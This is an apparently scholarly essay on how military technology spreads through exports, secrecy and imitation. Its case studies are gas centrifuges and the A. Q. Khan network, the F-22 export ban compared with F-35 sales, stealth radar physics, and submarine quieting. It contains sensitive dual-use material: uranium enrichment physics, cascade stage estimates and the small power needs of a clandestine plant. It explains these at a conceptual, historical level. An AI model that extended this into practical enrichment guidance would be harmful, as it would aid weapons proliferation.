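The most common type of reactor is the light water reactor, which American engineers first developed for submarines and which uses ordinary water as a coolant. Reactor makers had good reason to export, because designing a reactor and equipping factories to build it is expensive, and a single country may order only a few. Leonard Weiss, in *Some Nukes* (2010), warned that an expansion of nuclear power would lead manufacturers to export to poorer countries to recoup what they had invested in a limited home market. In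 the export model, the firm with civilian customers is in this position.

Access to reactors spread much further than the know-how to make them. By Miller's count, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes in 2017, but only 12 produced fuel rods for light water reactors. A few American, Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean firms designed and built most of the reactors.

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that governments used them to strengthen allies, build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, support other democracies. The companies' interest in exports does not explain this choice of partners. But Jeffrey Lantis examined the surge of agreements during the later "nuclear renaissance" and found that competition for market share mattered at least as much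 as strategy.

Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear technology spreads more easily when suppliers compete, because buyers can play them off against each other. To account for this, the export model must assume that a government that refuses a sale avoids the harm to its security only if nobody else makes the sale. If a rival would supply the same equipment, the government loses income by refusing and gains very little security.

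Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* divides the history of the nuclear market into a competitive period until 1974, a regulated one until 1990 and a tightly controlled one until 2014. China, India and Israel benefited from commercial rivalry in the first period, but exporters later coordinated their refusals to supply Brazil and Iraq. The turning point came in 1974, when India conducted a nuclear test using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules.

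In the same decade, the United States opposed planned sales of uranium enrichment or reprocessing plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. According to Miller, the US government at least partly succeeded in every case in stopping the export or tightening the safeguards on it. The sellers and buyers were willing, so the restraint came from governments.

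### How a centrifuge separates isotopes

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and the rest is almost entirely uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a bomb typically uses about 90 percent. The two isotopes behave the same way chemically, so engineers separate them using their small difference in mass. They convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed, and feed it into a centrifuge, a cylinder that spins at very high speed. The rotation pushes the heavier molecules harder towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. The centrifuge draws off the richer and poorer gas separately.

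The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is higher at the axis than at the wall by a factor of

α = exp(Δ*M*·*v*² / 2*RT*)

where Δ*M* is the difference in molar mass (0.003 kilograms per mole), *v* is the speed of the wall, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature and 300 metres per second, the speed of the best West German machine in 1960, α is about 1.06. At 450 metres per second, which the Americans were aiming for, it is about 1.13. The speed is squared, so a stronger rotor that can spin faster brings a large gain. In gaseous diffusion, the older method of forcing the gas through porous barriers, the factor is at most about 1.004 per step.

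Since one step achieves so little, engineers connect centrifuges in a cascade. Each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. If every stage multiplied the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.13, going from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 would take about 60 stages, compared with more than 1,600 for diffusion. Real centrifuges can achieve more separation per stage because gas also circulates along the rotor, repeating the separation inside each machine. Each machine handles very little gas, so each stage needs many of them side by side.

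The same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how operators arrange the cascade and how long they run it. A centrifuge plant is also easy to hide. A 1960 Union Carbide study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a small plant making weapons material would need about four megawatts of power and a modest building. A diffusion plant needed hundreds or thousands of megawatts. The study is among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

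### From a Soviet laboratory to Urenco

The basic design of the modern centrifuge came from a Soviet state programme. American engineers had tried centrifuges during the Second World War but gave up because the machines kept breaking. The Soviet Union put German and Austrian prisoners to work on centrifuges, and one of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, helped develop a short, simple rotor that ran reliably. After his release, the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in 1957 to describe the design, then recruited him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia.

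Zippe, who had brought the centrifuge technology out of the Soviet Union, also had an agreement with the West German company DEGUSSA that allowed free exchange of information about his work. This agreement helped keep the technology public. His final report, from July 1960, was unclassified, and copies reached libraries and foreign laboratories. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he had obtained one from an Italian on the distribution list.

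By 1960, according to the National Security Archive, West German and Dutch engineers were openly developing centrifuges to make reactor fuel, and Brazil had already bought several machines. The US Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification feared that China might one day buy them on the open market. The State Department expected West Germany to resist secrecy because it might make neighbouring countries suspect a weapons programme. Even so, the United States reached an understanding that year with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify the technology.

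The Commission later restricted private American companies' access to its latest data as well. Electro-Nucleonics, a firm founded to separate isotopes, wanted to work with nuclear materials and hinted at a $10 million lawsuit after the government refused it a licence.

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. Their joint company, Urenco, later enriched uranium for electricity companies in many countries. Opponents saw a military risk from the start. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, records that young people camping near the town that spring protested under the slogan "No A-bomb via Almelo".

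Urenco sold its customers enriched uranium but kept its centrifuge designs secret. This secrecy suited both its commercial interests and its governments' interest in security.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated technical documents on centrifuges and visited the Almelo plant. After India's nuclear test, he offered his help to Pakistan's government, and at the end of 1975 he returned home with stolen designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. The 1960 secrecy understanding was still in force, but the National Security Archive notes that it could not stop the theft.

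The suppliers mattered because a factory cannot learn from drawings alone how to make a rotor that survives such speeds. Pakistan bought hardened steel tubes from a Dutch company, electrical equipment for controlling the motors from a British one, and valves and gas-handling equipment from Swiss firms. Many parts had civilian uses or were not named on export control lists, so companies could often ship them legally. Commercial incentives spread the technology, as the argument about markets predicts, but only where governments had left gaps in export controls. Within a few years Pakistan had a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. The National Security Archive calls the American and allied effort to stop it half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first.

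From the late 1980s, Khan's own network sold centrifuge plans and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using middlemen and workshops in several countries. Libya ordered equipment for a whole enrichment plant and received drawings of a nuclear warhead. It handed over the drawings when it abandoned its weapons programme in 2003–04.

Khan ran a state laboratory that worked for a single buyer, the Pakistani government, but he still sought other customers and eventually sold a warhead design. How much his superiors knew is disputed, but the state either failed to prevent the sales or chose not to.

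### Whether civilian assistance led to weapons programmes

Khan's theft is only one case. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used his collection of agreements to test across many countries whether those that received civilian nuclear help later sought the bomb. He found that they were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, raised the likelihood. Trained people and working facilities make a weapons programme cheaper to start.

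One problem is that the agreements were not made at random. A government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for civilian help. Fuhrmann also found that suppliers favoured the enemies of their enemies, which suggests that some of the help went to dangerous regions, to countries that might have wanted weapons anyway.

Four scholars responded to the article in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010). Miller later tested a narrower claim, that nuclear power programmes lead to weapons programmes. He counted only countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction, because more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements without ever starting to build a reactor.

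Between 1954 and 2000, countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, compared with 0.25 percent for other countries. If countries with reactors under construction are added to the first group, its chance rises to 0.51 percent, against 0.20 percent for the rest, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. However, rich industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. When Miller adjusted for income and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40 percent higher for countries with power programmes, which was not a statistically significant difference. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller found no significant link between power and weapons programmes in any of his nine main models, and the estimate was negative in seven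 of them.

The order of events also counts against a strong link between nuclear power and weapons programmes. Miller lists 28 countries that had power programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the countries that did pursue weapons after 1954, only five started a power programme first. Only Argentina had a working power reactor beforehand, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to build a bomb. Power programmes also made little difference to whether countries succeeded. Four of the nine countries that had one while pursuing weapons acquired weapons, as did three of the eight without one.

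There are so few weapons programmes that reclassifying even one can change all such figures considerably. If North Korea moves from the second group to the first, the success rates become 50 percent with a power programme and 28.5 percent without. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that small changes in how researchers classify secret programmes can change the substance of a finding, which applies equally to Fuhrmann's result and Miller's.

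The two results are compatible if know-how matters more than access. The agreements Fuhrmann studied include training and research, which teach people skills they can use elsewhere. Importing a power reactor brings some of those skills too, but it also makes the buyer dependent on the supplier, which Miller argues is a restraint. Reactor purchases attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and sanctions can cut off imported fuel. From 1978, the United States exported only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. Selling reactors widely therefore gave governments a way to discourage their customers from building bombs.

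### Centrifuges built without a foreign supplier

A country that builds its own centrifuges in secret can avoid much of this pressure. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Scott Kemp (2014), a former State Department adviser, examined centrifuge development in 20 countries. He concluded that nearly all states could make the basic 1960s machine without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the engineering tools it required were once state of the art but that modern technology had far surpassed them. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that, by Kemp's count, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Sweden and Italy were among those that developed the technology independently, and neither built a bomb.

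Small teams were often enough. Australia's programme began with two people. In the United States, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 built and ran a working cascade within 15 months. The company also estimated how long other countries would need to build a plant that could supply a weapons programme. The National Security Archive published these estimates, in years:

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of US work |
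|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Partly industrial, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 | about 9 | about 7 |
| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8, with outside help | not possible | about 9, with advisers and imported equipment |

According to the 1964 estimates, keeping American know-how secret would delay an industrial country by three years and a partly industrial one by two. Only the least industrial countries would need outside help to build a plant at all. These were forecasts, but they suggest that secrecy gave only temporary protection, which is consistent with Kemp's history.

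His finding means that commercial sales can explain only part of the centrifuge's spread, since several countries didn't need a seller. But few of them started from nothing, because engineers could follow Zippe's published report. Some of the countries that caused the most concern also relied heavily on purchases. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea couldn't make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit or questionable foreign procurement.

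These states may have been able to develop the technology alone and bought it because that was faster. Buying did not guarantee success, however, as Libya ordered a whole plant from Khan's network and never got it working. Kemp attributes Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, to political and bureaucratic institutions that could not run a research programme.

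## Stealth fighters: the F-22 export ban and the F-35 sales programme

Lockheed Martin has built two stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, mainly for the US military. They share much of their technology, which makes them a close comparison. Congress banned foreign sales of the F-22 before it entered production, whereas the US government recruited foreign buyers for the F-35 while engineers were still designing it.

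A radar detects an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up their echo. Engineers express the strength of the echo as a radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the distance at which a radar can detect the aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section. To cut that distance by a factor of ten, designers must cut the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, by the historian Westwick (2021), reports that the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set this goal in 1974. Absorbent coatings help, but most of the reduction comes from shaping the aircraft so that it reflects waves away from the radar. These shapes often make aircraft unstable, so computers have to correct their flight faster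 than a pilot could.

### How Congress banned F-22 exports

The Air Force started the F-22 programme in the early 1980s to replace its F-15 fighters. Two teams of companies built competing prototypes under fixed-price contracts of $691 million each. According to *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (Gertler, 2013), a report by Congress's research service, each team reportedly also spent more than $1 billion of its own money. Lockheed's team, which won in 1991, therefore had an investment to recover, unlike a contractor whose costs the government reimburses. It soon had another reason to look for customers abroad, as successive cuts reduced the Air Force's planned purchase from an initial 750 aircraft to fewer than 200.

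In 1997 David Obey, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, added a sentence to the annual defence spending act. It forbids officials to use any money from the act to "approve or license the sale" of the F-22 to a foreign government. Officials cannot process a sale without spending money, so the sentence works as an export ban. Congress must renew it each year and has done so since fiscal 1998. Obey said he feared the technology could fall into the wrong hands. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette* (2008) reported that critics suspected he really wanted to end the programme sooner.

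Several governments wanted the F-22. Japan was looking for 40 to 50 fighters to replace its ageing F-4s and preferred the F-22. Australia's defence minister, Joel Fitzgibbon, said in 2008 that he would press American politicians for access to it, and Israel had also expressed interest.

Lockheed lobbied Congress to lift the ban. In June 2006 the House of Representatives voted to do so, by voice vote after a few minutes of debate, according to Government Executive's *House passes $427.4 billion Defense spending bill* (2006). Kay Granger, a Texas Republican whose Fort Worth district housed Lockheed's aeronautics division, had proposed the change. Obey said he was "significantly uncomfortable" with it. Bill Young, the Republican managing the bill, agreed to it but wanted sales limited to "unquestionable supporters" of the United States. The ban survived because House opponents of the change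 sided with the Senate when the two chambers merged their bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009).

Lockheed had lobbied for exports, so it was willing to sell the F-22 abroad but forbidden to. Its later public statements were more careful. When a reporter asked about foreign sales in 2009, a spokesman replied, "Our one customer is the U.S. Air Force", and said that any exports were up to the government. A contractor that depends on one buyer has good reason not to argue with it in public, so the remark is weak evidence that Lockheed had no interest in exporting.

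The Pentagon, which bought the F-22, was fairly open to exporting it. General Michael Moseley, the Air Force chief of staff, said in 2006 that he thought sales to allies would be acceptable but would need much discussion. Two years later Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said that the Pentagon had no objection in principle to selling the aircraft to Australia. By late 2009, however, an Air Force spokeswoman was defending the restriction on the grounds that the F-22 was so advanced. For some years, then, the Pentagon was more willing to export the aircraft than Congress, which wrote the law. The export model leaves out this difference because it treats the government as a single decision-maker.

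### The security risks of a sale

Iran was the standard example of the risk that a buyer's government might turn hostile. The United States sold it F-14s, its best fighters at the time, shortly before the 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power. Venezuela bought F-16s in 1982 and still had them under Hugo Chávez. Air & Space Forces Magazine called a similar change of government unlikely in Japan, Australia or Israel. It also quoted an Air Force colonel, Matthew Molloy, who argued in 2000 that the seller keeps some control after delivery, because a modern fighter soon becomes useless without spare parts and training. He believed this had happened to Iran's F-14s once American support stopped.

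An exporter cannot recover leaked technology by withholding spare parts. According to the Congressional Research Service, Japan would probably have preferred to make the F-22 under licence or share in its production rather than buy finished aircraft. Either arrangement would have given its engineers design and manufacturing knowledge. The Pentagon would have wanted to sell a less capable version and would have strongly resisted joint production. Japan had no record of passing on imported technology, but in 2002 members of its armed forces leaked secret data on Aegis, an American naval air-defence system. Some Americans also worried that Japanese companies might use F-22 manufacturing techniques in civilian products and compete with American firms.

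A first sale could also have led to others. South Korea once suggested that it might seek the F-22 if Japan got it, and a sale to Israel might have created pressure for comparable sales to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. In the export model, the harm to security from the first sale should therefore include the harm from later sales that it makes harder to refuse.

### The cost of an export version

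The Air Force had not designed the F-22 for foreign customers, so Lockheed would have had to modify it to protect American secrets. Lieutenant General Mark Shackelford, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in 2008 that the ban prevented the service from even studying those changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that the studies and modifications could cost a billion dollars.

Some of the companies had doubts too. Chris Raymond, a vice president at Boeing, which built the F-22's wings and rear fuselage, said in 2009 that the ban was only the first of many obstacles. He also mentioned the business case and how to divide the work with a foreign partner, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beyond the Obey Amendment*.

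Time was also running out because the Air Force was about to stop buying F-22s. Estimates of the cost of restarting production after a shutdown varied widely. A Lockheed spokeswoman put it below $200 million, but one of the company's consultants said Lockheed had given Japanese leaders a figure of $900 million. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in a study for the Air Force that shutting down for two years and restarting would cost $434 million more than closing for good. The last F-22 left the factory in December 2011, and Japan chose the F-35 the same month. Michael Wynne, a former Air Force secretary, still believed that Japan and Australia would "immediately partner" to reopen the line if Congress lifted the ban.

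The ban had helped create these obstacles. It gave the designers no reason to make the secret parts easy to remove, and it later stopped officials from learning what an export version would cost. If Congress had lifted the ban in 2012, there might still have been no exports, and an observer who looked only at that year would have blamed cost.

### Whether exports would have made the F-22 cheaper

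Supporters of exports argued that more customers would reduce the cost of each aircraft. Gertler gives a development cost of about $32.4 billion for a programme of 179 aircraft, or $181 million each. If Japan had bought another 50, the same cost would have been spread over 229 aircraft, at about $141 million each, an apparent saving of $40 million per aircraft.

This saving is only a change in an average. The US government had already spent the $32.4 billion, and a sale would have returned none of it unless Japan had paid a recoupment charge. If the charge had covered each exported aircraft's full share of development, the government would have received

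$32.4 billion × 50 / 229 ≈ $7.1 billion

or about $40 million for each of the 179 American aircraft. Only in that case would the saving have been real. The table sets the charge against a $1 billion redesign, assuming that the US government paid for it.

| Recoupment charge | Received from 50 exports | Balance after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Full share of development cost | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion gain |
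| 5 percent of the full share | $0.35 billion | $0.65 billion loss |
| Waived | Nothing | $1 billion loss |

Restarting production would have worsened the balance by up to $0.9 billion. But Japan was reportedly willing to pay for the redesign itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raising Hope with the Rising Sun*. In that case, even a small charge could have left the US government with a profit.

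Lockheed might have lost the sale if Japan had faced a full charge. The charge and the average production cost of about $186 million would together have brought the price to $327 million per aircraft, before any redesign. In June 2009 the trade press reported that Japan might be offered the F-22 for $290 million. John Murtha, who chaired the House defence spending panel, doubted that Japan could afford the aircraft at all if there was a gap in production.

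Exports can also make production cheaper, partly because workers become more efficient with practice. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that taxpayers would benefit only if the Air Force bought more F-22s after the Japanese order, and the Air Force had no funded plans to do so. Cuts to the American order raised the cost per aircraft far more than the lack of exports did. The same development cost, spread over the 750 aircraft originally planned, would have been $43 million each.

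### How often foreign buyers repay development costs

American law requires the Pentagon to recover a share of development and other one-off costs when it sells major weapons to foreign governments, but lets officials waive the charge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they may waive it if it would probably lose the sale, or if the larger production run will save the Pentagon enough on its own purchases to offset the lost revenue. They may also waive it to standardise equipment with certain allies, including Japan, Australia and Israel, the three countries that had shown interest in the F-22.

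Officials almost always approve waiver requests. GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that they denied three of the 813 requests they reviewed between fiscal 2012 and 2017. The waivers were worth nearly $16 billion, on sales of about $250 billion according to POGO's *Audit Finds Pentagon Waived Requirement to Repay Taxpayers $16 Billion*. Waivers were already common in the 1990s. GAO's *Military Exports* reported that in fiscal 1994 the Pentagon recovered $181 million and waived almost $273 million on sales to NATO countries and Japan.

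The policy became slightly stricter in 2025. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Recoupment of Nonrecurring Costs on Foreign Military Sales Cases* (2025) tells officials to collect 5 percent of these costs when a buyer applies for a waiver on or after 1 July that year. The money goes into a fund the Pentagon uses to buy equipment ahead of foreign orders, so it does not directly repay taxpayers for the original development.

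The recoupment charge *r* in the export model is therefore close to zero for many sales, yet the government still approves them. GAO found that officials put benefits such as compatible equipment among allies and work for American factories ahead of recovering the money. The model leaves out compatibility among allies. Since the government routinely gives up the charge, a low charge was probably not why it refused to export the F-22.

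### The F-35 and its foreign buyers

The Air Force wanted the F-35 as a cheaper companion to the F-22, with more emphasis on attacking ground targets. The United States asked allies to help pay for its development, and eight agreed: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. They committed more than $4.5 billion, including about $2 billion from Britain. This was a small part of the total cost, but it gave them some influence over the design and let their companies compete for work on every aircraft, including those for the US military. Japan stayed out because its restrictions on arms exports in principle prevented it from sending weapons parts and research data to the other partners, though it later became a customer.

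By the end of 2025, 19 countries besides the United States were partners in the F-35 programme or had ordered the aircraft, and Lockheed had delivered more than 1,200 in total, including those for the United States.

Countries that buy the F-35 get a stealth fighter but only part of the know-how. BAE Systems makes the rear fuselage in Britain, and Italy and Japan have assembly plants, so foreign workers learn some production skills. However, the United States keeps the source code, which programmers need in order to change the aircraft's software. In 2009 it refused to give the code even to Britain, the largest foreign contributor to the programme. Most buyers also depend on laboratories in the United States to update the data files that the aircraft uses to recognise enemy radars. Israel negotiated an unusual right to add some of its own electronic systems.

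The US government can also stop deliveries. Turkey had helped pay for the F-35's development, and its companies made hundreds of parts, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 after it received the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that the S-400's operators would learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey still wanted the jets, and Lockheed had already built the first ones for it.

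American policy can also change to allow a sale that the buyer and seller already wanted. On 17 September 2026 the State Department approved the possible sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia, with engines, spare parts and support, for an estimated $24.3 billion. Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) noted that the sale still needed to get through Congress. Saudi Arabia had wanted the aircraft for years. One obstacle was the American policy of ensuring that Israel, so far the only country in the Middle East with the F-35, has better American weapons than its Arab neighbours. The Biden administration had considered a sale as part of a deal in which Saudi Arabia would normalise relations with Israel, but the talks stalled.

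### Why Washington sold one fighter and kept the other

Both aircraft had a willing seller and willing foreign customers, so the difference in exports came mainly from government decisions. Export policy also partly determined the number of buyers. A supporter of the monopsony argument could say that the F-35 spread because it was never a single-buyer product, since eight allies helped to fund it, but those allies joined at Washington's invitation. Washington could have invited allies to join the F-22 programme too, and Japan might have paid for an export version.

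Having several partners probably made later exports easier. Engineers could plan from the start for what foreign users would and would not receive, so the F-35 did not need a costly redesign before its first foreign sale. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan* reports that General Norton Schwartz, who succeeded Moseley as Air Force chief, contrasted the F-35 with the F-22 in this way when he explained why Japan was unlikely to get the F-22. The partners also had their own money and jobs at stake, which made it harder for Congress to end foreign participation.

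The aircraft also differ in what the United States could lose by exporting them. A press report that Gertler cites gave the required radar cross-section as about one square centimetre for the F-22 and ten square centimetres for the F-35, with some gaps. By the fourth-root rule, a radar could detect the F-35 from about 1.8 times as far away as the F-22. The F-22 is also better in air combat. Congress may have judged that the F-22's secrets were worth more, or that American pilots would be in greater danger if they had to fight it. The comparison shows that permission determined which aircraft was exported, but it cannot show how much of the decision to ban F-22 exports was due to superior stealth, the lack of an export version or Obey's own views.

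Lockheed also had less to lose from the F-22 ban than another company would have. Gates recommended the F-35 to Japan's defence minister in May 2009, and when Japan eventually agreed, Lockheed still got the order. This may be why the company lobbied hard in 2006 but said little in public later, when it could offer the F-35 instead.

Russia and China have also begun to offer stealth fighters abroad. In November 2025 the head of Russia's state aircraft company said that a first foreign customer, widely believed to be Algeria, had received two Su-57s. Pakistan's government announced in June 2025 that China had offered it 40 J-35s, although its defence minister later played down a possible purchase. Like the United States, China has offered one stealth fighter to a close partner and kept another, the larger J-20, for its own air force.

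### A Soviet theory in an American aircraft

Part of the theory behind stealth spread without any sale. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from objects with sharp edges. An older method, called physical optics, treats each point on a surface as if it lay on an endless flat plane. This works well in the middle of a panel but fails near the edge, where the radar wave produces a different electric current in the metal. Ufimtsev calculated a separate contribution from the edges and added it:

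scattered field = contribution of the surfaces + contribution of the edges

The second term matters especially for a stealthy shape. If the panels reflect most of the wave away from the radar, much of the remaining echo comes from the edges, so a designer who leaves the edges out of the calculation will underestimate the echo.

The US Air Force had Ufimtsev's work translated in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician and radar specialist at Lockheed, used it in a computer program that predicted the radar cross-section of an aircraft made of flat panels. Lockheed then designed the angular F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft. Ufimtsev's theory was only one source for the design. Westwick also describes American research on radar scattering since the 1950s, computer programs that aerospace companies had already written, and more than a decade of government-funded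 work on computerised flight controls.

The Soviet state paid for military research and was its only customer, and no company stood to profit from publishing Ufimtsev's work. The theory became public because officials reportedly saw no military value in it. A government can keep a technology secret only if it recognises that the technology is worth hiding, and officials can easily misjudge basic research years before anyone finds a use for it.

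The Soviet Union had the theory first, in Russian, but did not build a stealth aircraft in the 1970s, so knowing the physics was not enough to build one.

### Whether rivals could copy a stealth fighter

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that complexity is the main barrier to copying military technology, and that imitation no longer saves a country much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the ship that had made earlier designs obsolete. China has found it much harder to match American fighters, even with modern communications and cyber espionage.

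*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, lists the opportunities other countries had to copy American stealth technology. Ufimtsev's theory was public, and American engineering professors had published technical work on stealth since the 1980s. Serbia shot down an F-117 in 1999, and Russia and China examined the wreckage. China later spied extensively on American stealth programmes. Yet in 2019, thirty years after the first stealth aircraft, no country other than the United States had a bomber like the B-2 or a fighter equal to the F-22.

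They think this is because a stealth aircraft has to be almost perfect. A couple of loose fasteners can make it much easier to detect, and its engines and flight software are just as demanding. At the time, they judged that the J-20 had underpowered engines and software problems. The J-20 also has small wings near its nose, which make it less stealthy, and they suspected that Chinese engineers used them because they could not yet control an aircraft with a better shape.

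Westwick gives similar evidence from the factories, where the coatings changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity, and the panels required unprecedented precision. Lockheed and Northrop, the maker of the B-2, had designers and production workers in the same building so that the workers could tell the designers when a part was impossible to make. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design group, claimed that the Soviet Union could not have copied an earlier aircraft, the SR-71, even with the blueprints, because it lacked the skill to cut, shape and weld titanium.

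Lockheed itself worried about losing such skills. When F-22 production ended, it stored more than 30,000 tools and fixtures and filmed each step of assembly so that it could train new workers if production resumed. Murtha warned that the country would lose all the skills involved in a three-year gap. The company had also needed to learn from mistakes such as the F-22's stealth materials, which reacted with its aluminium panels and corroded them. In 2010 the Pentagon expected to spend $228 million on repairs by 2016.

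If complexity is the main barrier to making stealth fighters, the number of buyers has little effect on how far the know-how spreads. Even a company free to sell the aircraft to everyone could not easily have passed on the ability to make them, and a rival that stole the designs would still have needed years of work. The export ban would then have limited access to the F-22 but done less to protect the knowledge behind it.

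The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was behind the United States but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be worth little when a small flaw lets an enemy find the aircraft first. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the article in *Correspondence: Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, slow imitators may lack money or suitable organisation rather than engineering knowledge.

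How long China was delayed also depends on what counts as catching up. China did not need an aircraft equal to the F-22 to threaten American tankers, radar aircraft and bases, and since 2019 it has built many more J-20s and introduced the J-35. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) quotes Major Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force officer, who describes a rapid Chinese programme to field stealth aircraft and heavy investment in air defences. He thinks Chinese analysts still misunderstand how the United States combines stealth with tactics. It is therefore easier to argue that China was delayed by a decade or two than that it was permanently blocked.

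Complexity and secrecy are also hard to separate as explanations for slow imitation, because a more complex aircraft has more details to keep secret. The published theory and the wreckage of one F-117 did not reveal how Lockheed controlled its materials and production, which remained classified. Espionage may have filled some of the gaps, but nobody outside China knows exactly how many. The basic centrifuge became easier to copy because modern tools can do more than its 1960s design requires. But stealth designers have to keep improving their aircraft as radars improve, so a copy of an old one soon loses much of its value.

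The F-22 and F-35 cannot settle this dispute, because the United States keeps the most sensitive designs of both secret. Britain, Italy and Japan may provide a better test. All three fly the F-35 and have factories that make parts for it or assemble it. Since 2022 they have also been jointly developing a stealth fighter, which they hope to have in service by 2035. If they match American aircraft without receiving the secret designs, complexity will look like a weaker barrier, at least for rich countries with experienced aircraft industries.

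## Submarine quieting and the Toshiba-Kongsberg machine tool sales

Sea water absorbs radio waves, so radar cannot find a submerged submarine. Navies listen for submarines instead, and a submarine hides by being quiet. The United States led the world in quieting for most of the Cold War and sold no nuclear submarines abroad. But in the early 1980s Japan, which had no nuclear submarines, sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter propellers.

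### What makes a submarine noisy

Navies search for nuclear submarines mainly with passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. The sound travels only one way, so if it spreads equally in all directions, the range *R* at which a sonar can hear a submarine depends on the sound power *P* that the submarine emits:

*R* ∝ √*P*

To cut the distance at which a submarine can be heard by a factor of ten, designers must cut its sound power by a factor of 100, compared with 10,000 for an aircraft's radar cross-section. In much of the ocean, a deep layer of water traps low-frequency sound and carries it much further than this rule suggests. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), the acoustics expert Ira Dyer said that a listener off Virginia could hear one watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar.

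One way a propeller makes noise is through cavitation. As water speeds up over a blade, its pressure drops in proportion to the square of the blade's speed. If the pressure drops far enough, bubbles of vapour form and then collapse loudly. Pressure increases with depth, so the speed at which cavitation starts rises roughly as √(1 + *h*/10), where *h* is the depth in metres. At 100 metres, a propeller can turn about 3.3 times as fast as at the surface before it cavitates.

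The second kind of propeller noise occurs even without bubbles. The hull and fins leave an uneven wake, and each blade receives a small jolt as it passes through the slower water. A seven-bladed propeller turning 100 times a minute produces 700 jolts a minute, or a hum of about 12 hertz, which is low enough to travel a very long way.

The machinery inside the submarine is also noisy. Pumps push coolant through the reactor, and gears convert the fast rotation of the turbines into the slow rotation of the propeller shaft. Their vibrations pass through the hull into the water. Each machine produces steady tones that a sonar operator can separate from the background noise of the sea. A diesel-electric submarine can switch off its engines and run on batteries, but early nuclear submarines had to keep their pumps running all the time.

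The US Navy learned how serious the problem of submarine noise was by tracking its own submarines. In the 1950s it began laying long lines of microphones on the seabed, a network called SOSUS. In 1961 stations on the American east coast tracked the USS *George Washington* across the Atlantic to Britain.

### How engineers made submarines quieter

The *Thresher*, launched in 1960, was the first quiet nuclear submarine. Its designers put the machinery on a large flexible mounting, or raft, so that less vibration reached the hull. This required flexible pipes that could carry sea water at great pressure and a bigger hull, which made the submarine a few knots slower. Another American submarine of the time, the *Tullibee*, used electric drive to avoid gears, but could barely reach 20 knots.

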